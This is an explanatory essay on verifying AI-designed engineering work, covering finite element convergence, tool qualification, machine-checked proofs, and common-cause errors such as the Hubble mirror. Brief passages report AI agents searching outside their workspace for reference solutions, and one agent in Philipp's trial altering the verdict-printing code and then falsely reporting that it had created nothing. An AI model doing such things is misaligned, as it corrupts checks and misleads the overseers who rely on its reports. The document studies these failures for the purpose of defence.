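Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, wrote the drawing program in 40 seconds from a fixed prompt. It had no access to the gate's code or to a correct drawing that Tan already had. The gate ran the program, loaded the resulting shape into a fresh process and measured it there. Positions and hole radii had to be correct to within a thousandth of a millimetre. The drawing passed all 23 checks on the first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer would have written a replacement that had to pass the same gate.

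One success is little evidence of how often the model draws correctly, as Tan points out. Tan's test of the gate before the study is more important. Tan altered the correct drawing in 15 ways, for example by moving a hole one millimetre or deleting a stiffener. The gate rejected all 15, including one in which the program printed the right overall dimensions but drew a hole in the wrong place. This is good evidence that the gate catches errors of those kinds, though it does not prove the gate sound.

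The gate also has to be safe from the program it is checking. Tan monitored the program while it ran, and the gate rejected test programs that tried to use the network or write files elsewhere. But Tan did not show that the operating system kept the program isolated. If a program could alter the gate or its files, the gate's soundness would depend on trusting the AI system after all. This concern is realistic, since Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had to isolate their AI agents more strictly after some looked for the reference solutions outside their workspace.

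The spar's dimensions were a separate weak point. An AI system had proposed them, and Tan adopted them as the specification. The gate would have accepted a drawing that matched the specification even if a dimension was badly chosen, so only Tan's review could catch that mistake.

### Whether a computed stress has settled

Engineers calculate the stresses with finite element analysis. Software divides the part into a mesh of thousands of small pieces, called elements, and solves approximate equations for how they push and pull on one another. A finer mesh usually brings the result closer to the exact solution, but nobody knows that solution for most real shapes. Engineers therefore repeat the calculation on finer meshes to see whether the result stops changing, which is called convergence.

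The following numbers are invented for illustration. Stresses are in megapascals (MPa), a unit of force per area, and the stress in the part may not exceed 400 MPa.

| Invented example | Coarse mesh | Medium mesh | Fine mesh | Change, medium to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles | 180 | 188 | 190 | 1.1% |
| Does not settle | 180 | 230 | 300 | 23.3% |

The last column is the difference between the medium and fine results, divided by the fine result. All six stresses are below 400 MPa. In the first row, another mesh refinement would probably give a little over 190 MPa. In the second row, the stress rose by 50 MPa and then by 70 MPa, so it could reach 400 MPa or more on the next mesh.

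Computed stresses often fail to settle at a sharp inner corner or where the model holds the part rigidly. The exact solution can be infinite at such a point, and then each finer mesh gives a larger value. Real corners are slightly rounded and real supports give a little, so the stress in the metal is finite, but the calculation can't be used to find it.

Before running the analysis, Tan set the largest acceptable change at 1% for movement and buckling and 5% for stress. The three meshes had 3,218, 12,152 and 47,046 elements. These are the results at the largest load:

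| Quantity | Coarse | Medium | Fine | Change, medium to fine | Converged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the tip (mm) | 31.345 | 31.351 | 31.354 | 0.01% | Yes |
| Buckling factor | 4.853 | 4.840 | 4.835 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Web stress (MPa) | 178.7 | 177.5 | 183.9 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Stiffener stress (MPa) | 77.6 | 98.4 | 117.8 | 16.4% | No |
| Flange stress (MPa) | – | 182.6 | 246.5 | 25.9% | No |

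Tan had expected the flange stress to keep rising at the fixed end, so the rule excluded the first 20 centimetres from that end. The highest remaining stress was then at the opposite end, in a corner where the model applied the load. It kept rising too, and nobody had foreseen this when writing the rule.

The final flange stress was 246.5 MPa, 53% of the 469 MPa at which the metal would start to deform permanently. But it grew by a factor of 1.35 from the medium mesh to the fine one. At that rate, two more refinements would bring it to about 449 MPa and a third to about 607 MPa, so 246.5 MPa is not a reliable figure to compare with the limit. Even a computed stress above the limit would not mean that a real spar would fail, because the peak may exist only in the model.

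The software therefore marked none of the four stress criteria, which covered two load levels in each of two directions, as passed. These went to an engineer, Tan, who recorded the problem as a limitation and left a better model for a later study. The model met the buckling criterion, which required a buckling factor of at least 1.5. This factor is the multiple of the reference load at which the model buckles, and it was 4.8 in one direction and 12.1 in the other.

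Tan later recalculated the flange stress without the last 20 centimetres at either end. The stress then changed by only 0.2%, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, so the problem was probably confined to the ends. Tan still did not change the verdict. Excluding both ends may well be the better rule, but an engineer who picks a rule after seeing the results can nearly always find one that the design passes. The stiffener stress remained unsettled even with the areas next to the flanges excluded.

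The web result is less reassuring than it looks in the table. The stress fell by 0.7% with the first mesh refinement and rose by 3.5% with the second, so the changes were getting larger. The result passed because the rule compares only the last two meshes. A fourth mesh would have been a useful check.

*PhyCAD* (2026), a system that tests AI-drawn parts in a similar way, avoids some of this trouble by ignoring the most stressed 1% of the part's volume. This keeps a meaningless stress peak in one corner from changing the score much, but it would do the same for a real weak spot of that size.

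### Accurate answers about the wrong part

Anyone relying on such an analysis needs to know whether the part matches the geometry that was checked, whether the calculation solves its equations accurately, and whether those equations describe the real part. Good evidence on one of these points does little to settle the others.

The gate showed that the drawing matched the specified geometry. Tan did not make the spar. Anyone who did would also have to measure the finished part, just as Puschner and colleagues compared finished chips with their design files.

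Convergence is evidence that the calculation is accurate, as are tests of the solver on problems with known answers and checks that the forces balance. The forces balanced almost perfectly in all 12 of Tan's basic stress calculations, including those whose flange stresses had not settled, so a force-balance check cannot replace a comparison of meshes.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the equations describe a real spar. Tan's model treats the metal plates as perfectly shaped surfaces and gives the beam no sideways support. The modeled beam buckles by bending sideways and twisting, so the buckling factor depends heavily on how a real wing would hold the beam. A finer mesh would only make the result for the unsupported beam more precise.

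One simplification did show up in the results. The model applied the load through a rigid link and assumed that the link turned by only a tiny angle *θ*, which introduces a relative error of about *θ*<sup>2</sup>/2. The tip turned by 0.0202 radians, a little over one degree, which gives an error of about 0.0002. A more detailed calculation showed an imbalance of almost exactly that size. The two calculations agreed to within 2%, but Tan had decided beforehand that a person would judge this comparison, because nobody had established that the link was valid for larger rotations. Most simplifications don't show up this way, and engineers find them only by questioning the model or testing a real part.

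*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a structural design system with three layers of checks. Its developers test the solver on ten standard problems, look for misread inputs such as a span confused with a total length, and compare the results with the limits in design codes. A design could pass all three layers and still be unsafe if the model left out a load or a weak joint.

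### Solvers written by language models

Recent evidence supports Tan's use of an established solver. Hamdi and colleagues asked 15 language models to write finite element programs for 17 tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 87.1% of attempts without being able to run its code. It was much worse at writing tests, only about half of which accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones.

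Some models could also run and revise their programs before submitting them, but they still submitted 249 wrong ones. Hamdi and colleagues used other language models to classify how the checking had failed. The tests covered too little in 73.1% of cases and contained the same error as the program in 28.5%.

The researchers then gave the testing to a separate agent that could run the program but not read its source code. This pair of agents had an estimated 88.8% chance of succeeding on three attempts in a row, compared with 78.8% for the best single agent. However, the pair used two stronger models that had not been tried as single agents, so separating the roles may explain only part of the improvement.

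### Tool qualification in aviation

Aviation engineers can use the DO-330 standard to decide when they may rely on a tool for developing or checking aircraft software, a process called tool qualification. The US Federal Aviation Administration recognises the standard as an acceptable method, though not the only one, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

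According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), a company has to qualify a tool that replaces, shortens or automates a required step, unless somebody independently verifies the tool's output. Most projects do not qualify their compiler, which turns source code into a working program, because engineers test the program afterwards.

Qualification has five levels. The strictest has 76 objectives and applies, for example, to a tool that writes the most safety-critical code if nobody reviews it. The lowest has 14 objectives and covers many checking tools, which can miss an error but cannot introduce one into the aircraft. At that level, the company does not have to show how the tool was developed.

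The European Union Aviation Safety Agency takes the same approach to AI. It suggests that AI-based tools may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify their output, and that otherwise the effort spent on qualification should match the risk.

DO-330 does not cover structural analysis, but its reasoning fits Tan's study well. The language model needs no qualification for the geometry that the gate checks, because the engineer is relying on the gate. The engineer therefore needs evidence that the gate works. Qualifying a tool would still not show that a model of a wing is realistic.

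### Breaking a real part

A separate FAA rule on the strength of the aircraft itself requires manufacturers to test the structure unless they can show that their analysis is reliable (FAA, *Proof of Structure*, 2014). For complex structures in modern aircraft, the FAA considers finite element analysis reliable only when full-scale tests have validated it. The US rule for large helicopters likewise allows analysis only for kinds of structure on which experience has shown the method to work (eCFR, *Proof of structure*).

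How much testing a manufacturer has to do depends on how new the structure is. Earlier tests may be enough if the structure is nearly identical to one already tested, while a similar design usually needs some additional tests. A new kind of structure normally has to carry the highest load expected in service without harmful permanent deformation, and then a larger load, called the ultimate load, without failing. An AI-drawn spar of familiar shape might therefore need little testing, but one of unfamiliar shape would need the full set of tests no matter how well its calculations had converged.

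The FAA also expects engineers to investigate any disagreement between test and analysis, even if the part did not break. A part that survives for reasons the model doesn't include may fail under a load that nobody tested. If a manufacturer relies on tests alone for a metal part with no alternative path for the load, it can multiply the flight loads by 1.15 to allow for weaker metal in later copies.

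### One author and one part

Tan designed the study, approved the criteria, reviewed the gate and made the final judgements, so nobody independent checked the work. The study covered one part, and the main calculations ran only once. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe, that it meets certification requirements, or that using AI saved time.

Tan had also analysed the spar in April 2026, before writing the rules, and later audited the records of that work. The records listed some checks as formal or statistical verification, but the surviving evidence showed only that a person had made a judgement and not recorded it. None of the 22 audited items had all the evidence the new rules require. Tan notes that this does not make the earlier engineering wrong.

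## Machine-checked proofs and what they leave unproved

In formal verification, a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification. The proof covers every input and every sequence of events that the model allows, including ones no tester would think of. By contrast, Tan's gate measured a single drawing, and a test of Intel's Pentium could cover only a tiny share of the possible divisions. The proof also holds no matter who designed the system, so it can rule out deliberate flaws as well as mistakes, as long as they would violate the specification.

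### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose water enters a tank through a valve, and the tank overflows at a depth of 100 centimetres. A controller reads the level once a second. If the reading is 90 centimetres or more, it orders the valve to shut, and otherwise it lets the valve open. An engineer wants to prove that the tank never overflows, and makes four assumptions:

- The level starts below 90 centimetres.
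- The sensor always gives the true level.
- The level never rises faster than 2 centimetres per second.
- The valve shuts completely within 3 seconds of the order, and no water gets in while it is shut.

Now take any moment when the level is above 90 centimetres, and go back to the last time it was exactly 90. Within a second of that time, the controller took a reading and ordered the valve to shut. Every later reading was also above 90, so the controller never cancelled the order, and the valve shut within another 3 seconds. The water therefore rose for at most 4 seconds:

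highest level ≤ 90 + 2 × (1 + 3) = 98 centimetres

This argument covers every pattern of filling and emptying as long as the assumptions hold, whereas a year of testing would cover only the patterns that occurred that year.

To have a computer check the argument, the engineer writes the controller, the assumptions and the claim in a formal language, and breaks the reasoning into small steps. A proof assistant, a program such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq, then mechanically checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding the steps may take months of skilled work.

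If the sensor reads 3 centimetres too low, the controller reacts at a true level of 93, and the water can reach 101 centimetres. If the valve takes 5 seconds to shut, the water can reach 102. The proof contains no error in either case, but it no longer applies to this tank. Anyone who relies on it has to trust four things that the proof itself does not establish:

| What has to be right | In the tank example | How it could be wrong |
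|---|---|---|
| The specification | The level never reaches 100 cm | A controller that never opens the valve also meets it |
| The model of the hardware and physics | The four assumptions | A worn valve takes 5 seconds to shut |
| The proof checker | The program that checks each step | A bug lets it accept a false step |
| The translation to the running system | The software that turns the proved program into machine instructions | It confuses centimetres with millimetres |

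Some projects publish their own version of this table. The Ethereum Foundation has one for proofs about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. That table includes the model of the RISC-V instruction set, the software that transfers definitions into the proof assistant, and the theorem statements.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known large proof concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that shares out memory and processor time and stops programs from interfering with one another. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that seL4's code, written in the language C, does only what its specification allows.

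The proof took about 20 person-years, nearly half of them spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about two. During the proof work, the team found 144 bugs in C code it had already tested. Later proofs covered more properties, and Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers (2026), in *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints*, put the total at about 480,000 lines of proof for a kernel of 10,000 lines.

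The seL4 developers publish their assumptions. The main ones are:

- The processor works as its manual describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- A few hundred lines of assembly code, written directly in the processor's own instructions, are correct. Some of them manage the processor's caches and its tables of memory addresses.
- The start-up code leaves the kernel in the right initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are switched off or under the control of trusted software.
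- For the proof that programs cannot read one another's secrets, no information leaks through timing.

The timing assumption excludes weaknesses such as Meltdown and Spectre. The original list also included the C compiler, but the developers have since removed it for some processors by proving that the machine instructions match the C code.

If a factory ran its tank controller on seL4, a faulty display program could not overwrite the controller's memory. But if the controller itself contained a mistake, seL4 would still run it. Iammongkol and colleagues use seL4 to isolate the parts of a network firewall. The part that logs users in is unverified and may give someone the wrong role, but it cannot corrupt the verified part that decides which requests to allow.

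### Where bugs turned up in verified software

Two groups of researchers have tested verified software to see what the proofs had missed. One target was CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces do what the C program does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification.

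Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared the results. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong instructions for some valid program. CompCert's errors lay outside its proof or in the model behind it. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the verified stages. Others arose because the model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number in one type of instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions containing numbers too large to encode.

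Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle stages of CompCert, although the same method found bugs in those stages of every other compiler they tested. They also tested a newer version of CompCert for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation. This is strong evidence that the proof made a practical difference.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. It found 16 bugs, none in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the proved program to the operating system, the network and the disk. For example, a crash while one system was saving its state could lose data. Three other bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. One tool reported success when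 the program searching for a proof had crashed.

Neither search can show how many bugs remain, but both suggest that reviewers of a verified system should spend most of their testing time on the interfaces between its proved and unproved parts, especially on the proof's assumptions about how disks, networks and sensors behave.

### What AI has done to the cost

Few projects could commit 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, published in December, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) predicted that AI would change this. He argued that proofs suit language models particularly well, because a model's nonsense does no harm if the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

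Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that the company's model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with Theorem, a formal methods company. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for crashes by running software on vast numbers of generated inputs. Each library has small test programs that feed it these inputs. Claude turned these tests into theorems, in some cases after fixing bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

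EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 MB. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all.

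Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude's proofs run to 180 million lines, which would take nearly six years to read at one line per second without a break. Nobody has to read them, because a reviewer can study the short statement of what Claude proved and let the proof checker verify the proofs.

That statement is far weaker than the one for seL4. An image library could satisfy it while turning every picture green, and a tank controller could satisfy it while letting the tank overflow. The properties were also easy to state, since almost any program should avoid memory errors. A factory program needs properties specific to its task, and a language model that writes both the program and the properties may build the same misunderstanding into each, as GPT-5.5 did with the gripper's sensor. The costs of seL4 and the 123 libraries are therefore not directly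 comparable, but the library project shows that AI can produce correct proofs in quantities no human team could.

### Checking the tools that check the proofs

Kleppmann's argument depends on a checker that never accepts a false proof. Proof assistants come close, because a small core checks every step. Many other verification tools translate the program and its specification into logical formulas and use another program, a solver, to determine whether any counterexample exists, without checking a proof. Anyone can inspect a counterexample the solver finds, but when it reports none, the user has nothing to inspect and must trust a large and complicated program.

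Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had solvers write a certificate that justifies each such answer. A tiny example has two unknowns, *x* and *y*, each either true or false, and four conditions:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

The certificate needs two steps to show that no values meet all four conditions. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would make it false, so *x* must be true. But then condition 3 makes *y* true and condition 4 makes it false, which is a contradiction. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker never has to search and can therefore be simple enough to verify.

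AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct. Philipp reviewed the specifications but not the code or the proofs. The finished checkers confirmed all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 programs. The programs were Philipp's own examples and the checkers themselves, so the result does not show how well the method would work on other people's software.

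The work also uncovered errors in existing tools. Three proof checkers accepted false proofs, and several solvers reported that no solution existed when one did. One checker read 010 as 8, because a leading zero marks a base-8 number in some programming languages, and so accepted a proof about the wrong formula. Another solver ignored some input commands and produced a valid proof of a different problem. Checking only that the proof is valid would miss this error, so a checker must also confirm for itself which problem the proof is about.

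Philipp then tested whether false claims could get through. The verified checkers rejected all five false proofs, but the ordinary tools that enforced the working rules had six gaps. For instance, they blocked only some ways of editing a locked specification, and they accepted all seven tests that tested nothing. After Philipp closed the gaps, every attack in the collection failed, but the repairs were written for those attacks and may not stop others. The protective tools still run under the same computer account as the agents, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

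In an earlier version of the trial, Philipp instructed agents to deceive the system. They refused or stopped, but one had already altered the code that prints the verdict. It stated in its report that it had created nothing. Anyone relying on AI-written proofs should therefore run the checker separately, on a computer the AI cannot change.

Even then, the specifications remain unproved, and Philipp writes that they "matter most, and no tool can check them". One specification needed six reviews by separate agents and failed four of them, although the automatic check had reported complete success every time. Another required every accepted proof to be valid but did not require the checker to accept valid proofs, so a checker that rejected everything would have met it. Similarly, an inlet valve that never opens would meet a requirement that the tank not overflow. The reviewing agents came from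 the same family of models as the agents that wrote the specifications, and Philipp warns that the two groups' errors may not be independent.

### From programs to machines

Some researchers want proofs about the behaviour of physical machines as well as software. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful hardware should run only programs that come with a proof that they obey stated rules. They argued that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". One of their examples is a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make dangerous sequences.

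*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, generalises the idea into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the tank example, the four assumptions are the world model and the 100-centimetre limit is the specification. The specification may set a maximum probability of harm instead of excluding harm altogether.

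In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson doubts that machine-checked proofs will work for the dangers that matter most, because proofs are about symbols rather than physical things. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the program, but guaranteed nothing about parachutes, dust or a short circuit. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of Mars mission risk to software, and adds that about half of these missions have failed. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

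### Designing machines so that they can be proved safe

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post, agreeing with most of the specific points but not the conclusion. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can judge every program, but Omohundro argued that this is no obstacle because engineers can choose to build systems whose safety they can prove. Suppose a controller has to search for a plan, and nobody can predict how long the search will take. The designer can program the controller to stop searching after one second and switch to a simple safe action. The designer can then easily prove that the controller always responds in time, even though the search is still unpredictable.

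Iammongkol and colleagues built a firewall whose access rules can use only a few simple comparisons, such as whether a user's role is high enough. They generated about 4,000 lines of C from a 245-line specification, and a solver proved automatically that the code enforces any set of rules written in this form. In exchange for automatic proof, they gave up features such as wildcards, which let one rule cover many similar web addresses. The proof does not show that any particular set of rules is good.

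Another reader thought that predicting a complicated physical system would take an impossibly large computer. Omohundro pointed out that a proof need not simulate anything, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If *m* is the mass, *v* the speed, *k* the stiffness of the spring and *x* the distance from the resting point, then the total energy *E* stays constant:

½*mv*<sup>2</sup> + ½*kx*<sup>2</sup> = *E*, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*)

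With an energy of 1 joule and a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the weight never moves more than 10 centimetres from its resting point, however long it swings. The tank proof similarly needs an upper limit on how fast the water rises rather than a simulation of the flow. A crude model is good enough for a safety proof if all its errors are on the cautious side, which is much easier to achieve than accuracy.

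This reply is less helpful when nobody knows a cautious limit. Dickson's example is a proof that a DNA sequence cannot harm anyone, which would require a model of the human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also thought such a proof was far beyond present science. Omohundro would settle for a synthesis machine that makes only sequences a regulator has approved with a digital signature, and a proof that the machine always checks the signature. That is realistic to prove, but people would still have to decide which sequences are harmful, and the proof does not cover their decisions.

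Dickson also expected AI to help with writing proofs but not much with modelling the world or writing specifications. Omohundro repeated predictions that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as someone with a PhD. The evidence from 2026 fits both views, since Claude produced its proofs for the 123 libraries quickly and Philipp's hardest problems were in the specifications.

### Design rules and hostile designers

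Omohundro's main example of successful engineering is the bridge. The world has about 5 million bridges, and they rarely fail, because engineers follow well-tested rules. Omohundro suggests writing those rules in a language such as Lean. An AI system that designs a bridge would also supply a proof that the design follows the rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the designer. Tan's gate did something similar on a small scale for the geometry of the spar.

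Another commenter objected that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could obey every rule and exploit whatever they leave out. Omohundro agreed that today's practices would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, and proposed proofs that cover every action a specified class of attackers could take.

The objection is serious for AI-designed machinery, even when the designer is not hostile. The search in the vault example picked plans that fooled the camera without any wish to deceive. A program that searches for the cheapest bridge within the rules may likewise produce a design that the people who wrote the rules never considered. For an unfamiliar design, it is therefore safer to prove the outcome itself, for example that stress stays below a limit under every permitted load, than to prove only that the design follows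 the usual rules. The proof would still depend on the model of the metal and the joints.

An attacker can also work below the level of the model. Omohundro mentions Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads certain memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells change. In a digital model of the memory, reading one cell has no effect on another, so a proof based on that model would miss the attack. Omohundro proposes extending the model to include the memory's electrical behaviour. Researchers can add an effect to a model only once they know about it, so they could not have included the influence of the unconnected cells in Thompson's circuit before he found it.

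In 2024 a container ship lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six people. Omohundro considered this a design failure that better methods could prevent. A commenter replied that circuit diagrams leave out power supply failures, so a proof could cover only the threats somebody had listed. The commenter added that most such accidents probably begin after the design stage, when managers cut costs, builders make mistakes or crews ignore the manual.

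Omohundro accepted that proofs cannot prevent physical failures in general. They can establish a limit on the probability of failure, given the failure rates of the parts, and show that a failure does limited damage. For example, a ship could have an anchor that drops by itself when the power goes out. Dickson doubted that probabilities would be enough, because the supporters of guaranteed safety themselves expect adversaries, who look for the rare cases where a system fails. This criticism is right about attacks, but a sound limit on the probability of failure from wear and accidents would still be very useful, and most machines don't have one now.

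### Proofs in use, and the machine in front of the reviewer

Proofs about parts of physical systems already exist. One commenter cited ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them whether to climb or descend. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues published a formal verification of it in 2015, but a later reply noted that the proof covered a simplified part of the problem and assumed that aircraft respond correctly to the advice. The researchers used simulations to examine many of the issues the proof raised. Omohundro agreed that engineers will for some time have to combine proved parts in unproved ways.

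Chip designers do the same. One commenter cited a 2023 proof that a circuit for dividing 64-bit floating-point numbers is correct. The proof took a computer 7.5 hours, although the circuit has 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs of inputs. But designers could prove only small parts of a chip correct this way, and they relied on simulated tests for the whole chip.

Dickson's last point is that even with a perfect proof, a buyer still has to check that the machine delivered is the one the proof describes, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects. For a chip, that can mean destroying it to examine it under a microscope, as Puschner and colleagues did. Dickson concludes that proofs about physical systems will need intensive and continuing inspections. Omohundro proposes hardware that erases its secret keys if tampered with, and trustworthy records of how each component was made and maintained.

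For simple machinery the inspection can be modest, because the proof shows what to measure. The tank's engineer has to know that the sensor is accurate, that the water rises no faster than 2 centimetres per second and that the valve shuts within 3 seconds. The engineer can measure all of these before the tank enters service, without letting it overflow, but has to repeat the measurements as the equipment ages. If the valve starts taking 4 seconds to shut, the highest possible level is 100 centimetres and the proof no longer rules out an overflow.

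## The Hubble mirror and errors shared by maker and checker

A measurement made before first operation can be wrong if the instrument that makes it is faulty. NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 with a main mirror that had passed its final test, and within two months found that the telescope could not focus properly. It should have gathered 70% of a star's light into a circle with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that much light filled a circle seven times as wide. NASA set up a board of investigation under Lew Allen, the director of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The board's report, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), traced the fault to one optical instrument that the mirror's maker, Perkin-Elmer, had used both to guide the polishing and to certify the result.

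### A mirror polished to the wrong template

Perkin-Elmer's opticians shaped the 2.4-metre mirror in cycles. They reflected light from the surface to find errors in its shape, then polished away a little glass where needed. Spherical mirrors are easy to test this way, but Hubble's mirror had to differ slightly from a sphere. The opticians therefore viewed it through a null corrector, a set of small optical parts that makes a mirror of the correct shape look spherical. The null corrector serves as a template, and the reflected light forms straight, evenly spaced stripes when the mirror matches it.

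Perkin-Elmer's template consisted of two small mirrors and a lens, and the distances between them had to be right to within 0.01 millimetres. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, or 130 times the permitted error. Technicians had set its position by reflecting light from the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole covered the end of the rod, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, so the light probably bounced off the cap instead of the rod. The board could not be certain because the records were missing, but a trial with the same equipment in 1990 showed that the mistake was easy to make. There was also a clue at the time, because the adjusting screws could not move the lens as far as the measurement required and somebody inserted spacers.

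The polished mirror fitted the template almost perfectly, to within 0.014 wavelengths of the red laser light used in the test. But it missed the intended shape by 0.4 wavelengths, nearly 30 times as much. This error was about 250 nanometres in the reflected light, ten times the tolerance. Repeating the test with the same instrument could not have revealed the error, and further polishing would only have brought the mirror closer to the template's wrong shape.

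Engineers use the term "common-cause error" for a single mistake that affects both a product and the check meant to catch it, or several checks at once.

### Cruder tests that were right

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that did not depend on the misplaced lens, and both showed the error.

One was a stand-in for the mirror, built to reflect light as a perfect main mirror would. Technicians swung it under the template at the start and end of each test session to check the alignment. The stripes should have been straight, but they were curved. Perkin-Elmer blamed the stand-in, which did contain a small design error. But the board found it accurate to better than 0.14 wavelengths, enough to detect an error about three times as large.

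The other instrument was a null corrector made only of lenses, which the opticians had used for the early shaping. In May 1981 they used it again to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. The photograph from that test shows curved stripes across the whole mirror, and analysis in 1990 put the error at 0.4 wavelengths. At the time the opticians needed only the innermost stripes, and Perkin-Elmer considered this instrument less reliable than the template. The lens corrector was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths, a twentieth of the error it showed.

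Perkin-Elmer had concluded that only the template could confirm the mirror's shape to 0.01 wavelengths. Even if that was true, a coarser instrument could still show that the template was badly wrong, as a tape measure can show that a micrometer is out by a centimetre. Dismissing both warnings also meant assuming that each of the cruder instruments had its own fault, when a single fault in the template would explain both warnings.

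The company called the template "certified" and the other two instruments "uncertified", but it did not define the terms, and the board found no record of any certification. The template's designers intended staff to be able to recheck the spacing at any time. But Hubble's mirror required a longer measuring rod than an earlier prototype did, the longer rod did not fit into the assembled instrument, and nobody measured the spacing again.

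Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror under a subcontract, using two null correctors that differed from Perkin-Elmer's. The mirror matched both to within 0.014 wavelengths, and the board had every reason to think the mirror's shape was correct. Testing either company's mirror with the other's instruments could have exposed the error, but the companies were competitors and exchanged little technical information. Hubble's small secondary mirror went through two independent tests and met its specification.

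Nobody tested the image quality of the complete telescope before launch. A test at full accuracy would have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly, because it needed other mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. A much less demanding test could have caught an error of this size. Engineers tested the assembled telescope through an opening about 0.3 metres wide, but only to confirm where it focused. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for gross errors. The project was over budget, behind schedule and threatened with cancellation, and its managers did not seriously consider the recommendation.

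Unlike the owner of the vault, the people checking the mirror had all the knowledge they needed. Some of Perkin-Elmer's staff were deeply concerned about the curved stripes, but their division did not share the data with the company's best optical scientists. Most of the test procedures did not state the expected result, so inexperienced staff could not recognise a bad one. Engineers can avoid this by writing down each check's expected result and accuracy beforehand. If two checks then disagree by more than their accuracy allows, engineers should hold the product until someone finds out why.

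### What a second check is worth

Suppose 1,000 designs each contain one flaw, and each of two checks misses 10% of such flaws. The first check misses 100. The value of the second depends on how many of those 100 it catches:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

| Relation between the checks | Missed by the first | Of these, missed by the second | Missed by both |
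|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| Partly shared weaknesses | 100 | 50 | 5% |
| Identical weaknesses | 100 | 100 | 10% |

Two checks that each miss 10% of flaws can therefore miss anything up to 10% together, depending on how much their misses overlap. A third check that also misses 10% would reduce the combined figure to 0.1% if all three were independent, but would change nothing if all three missed the same flaws. The final test of Hubble's mirror used the same template as the polishing tests, so it was bound to miss the error caused by the template's misplaced lens.

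### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Two checks that share an instrument can fail together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson used 27 programs to test whether people who share only a specification also make the same mistakes.

Students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million more test cases and compared their outputs with those of another, heavily tested program.

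The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right results in 99% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so that independence predicts. In two cases, eight programs failed together. The overlap could be extreme for particular pairs. One program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and each time a certain program from the University of California at Irvine failed too. If the two had been independent, they would most likely not have failed together even once:

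323 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.3 expected joint failures

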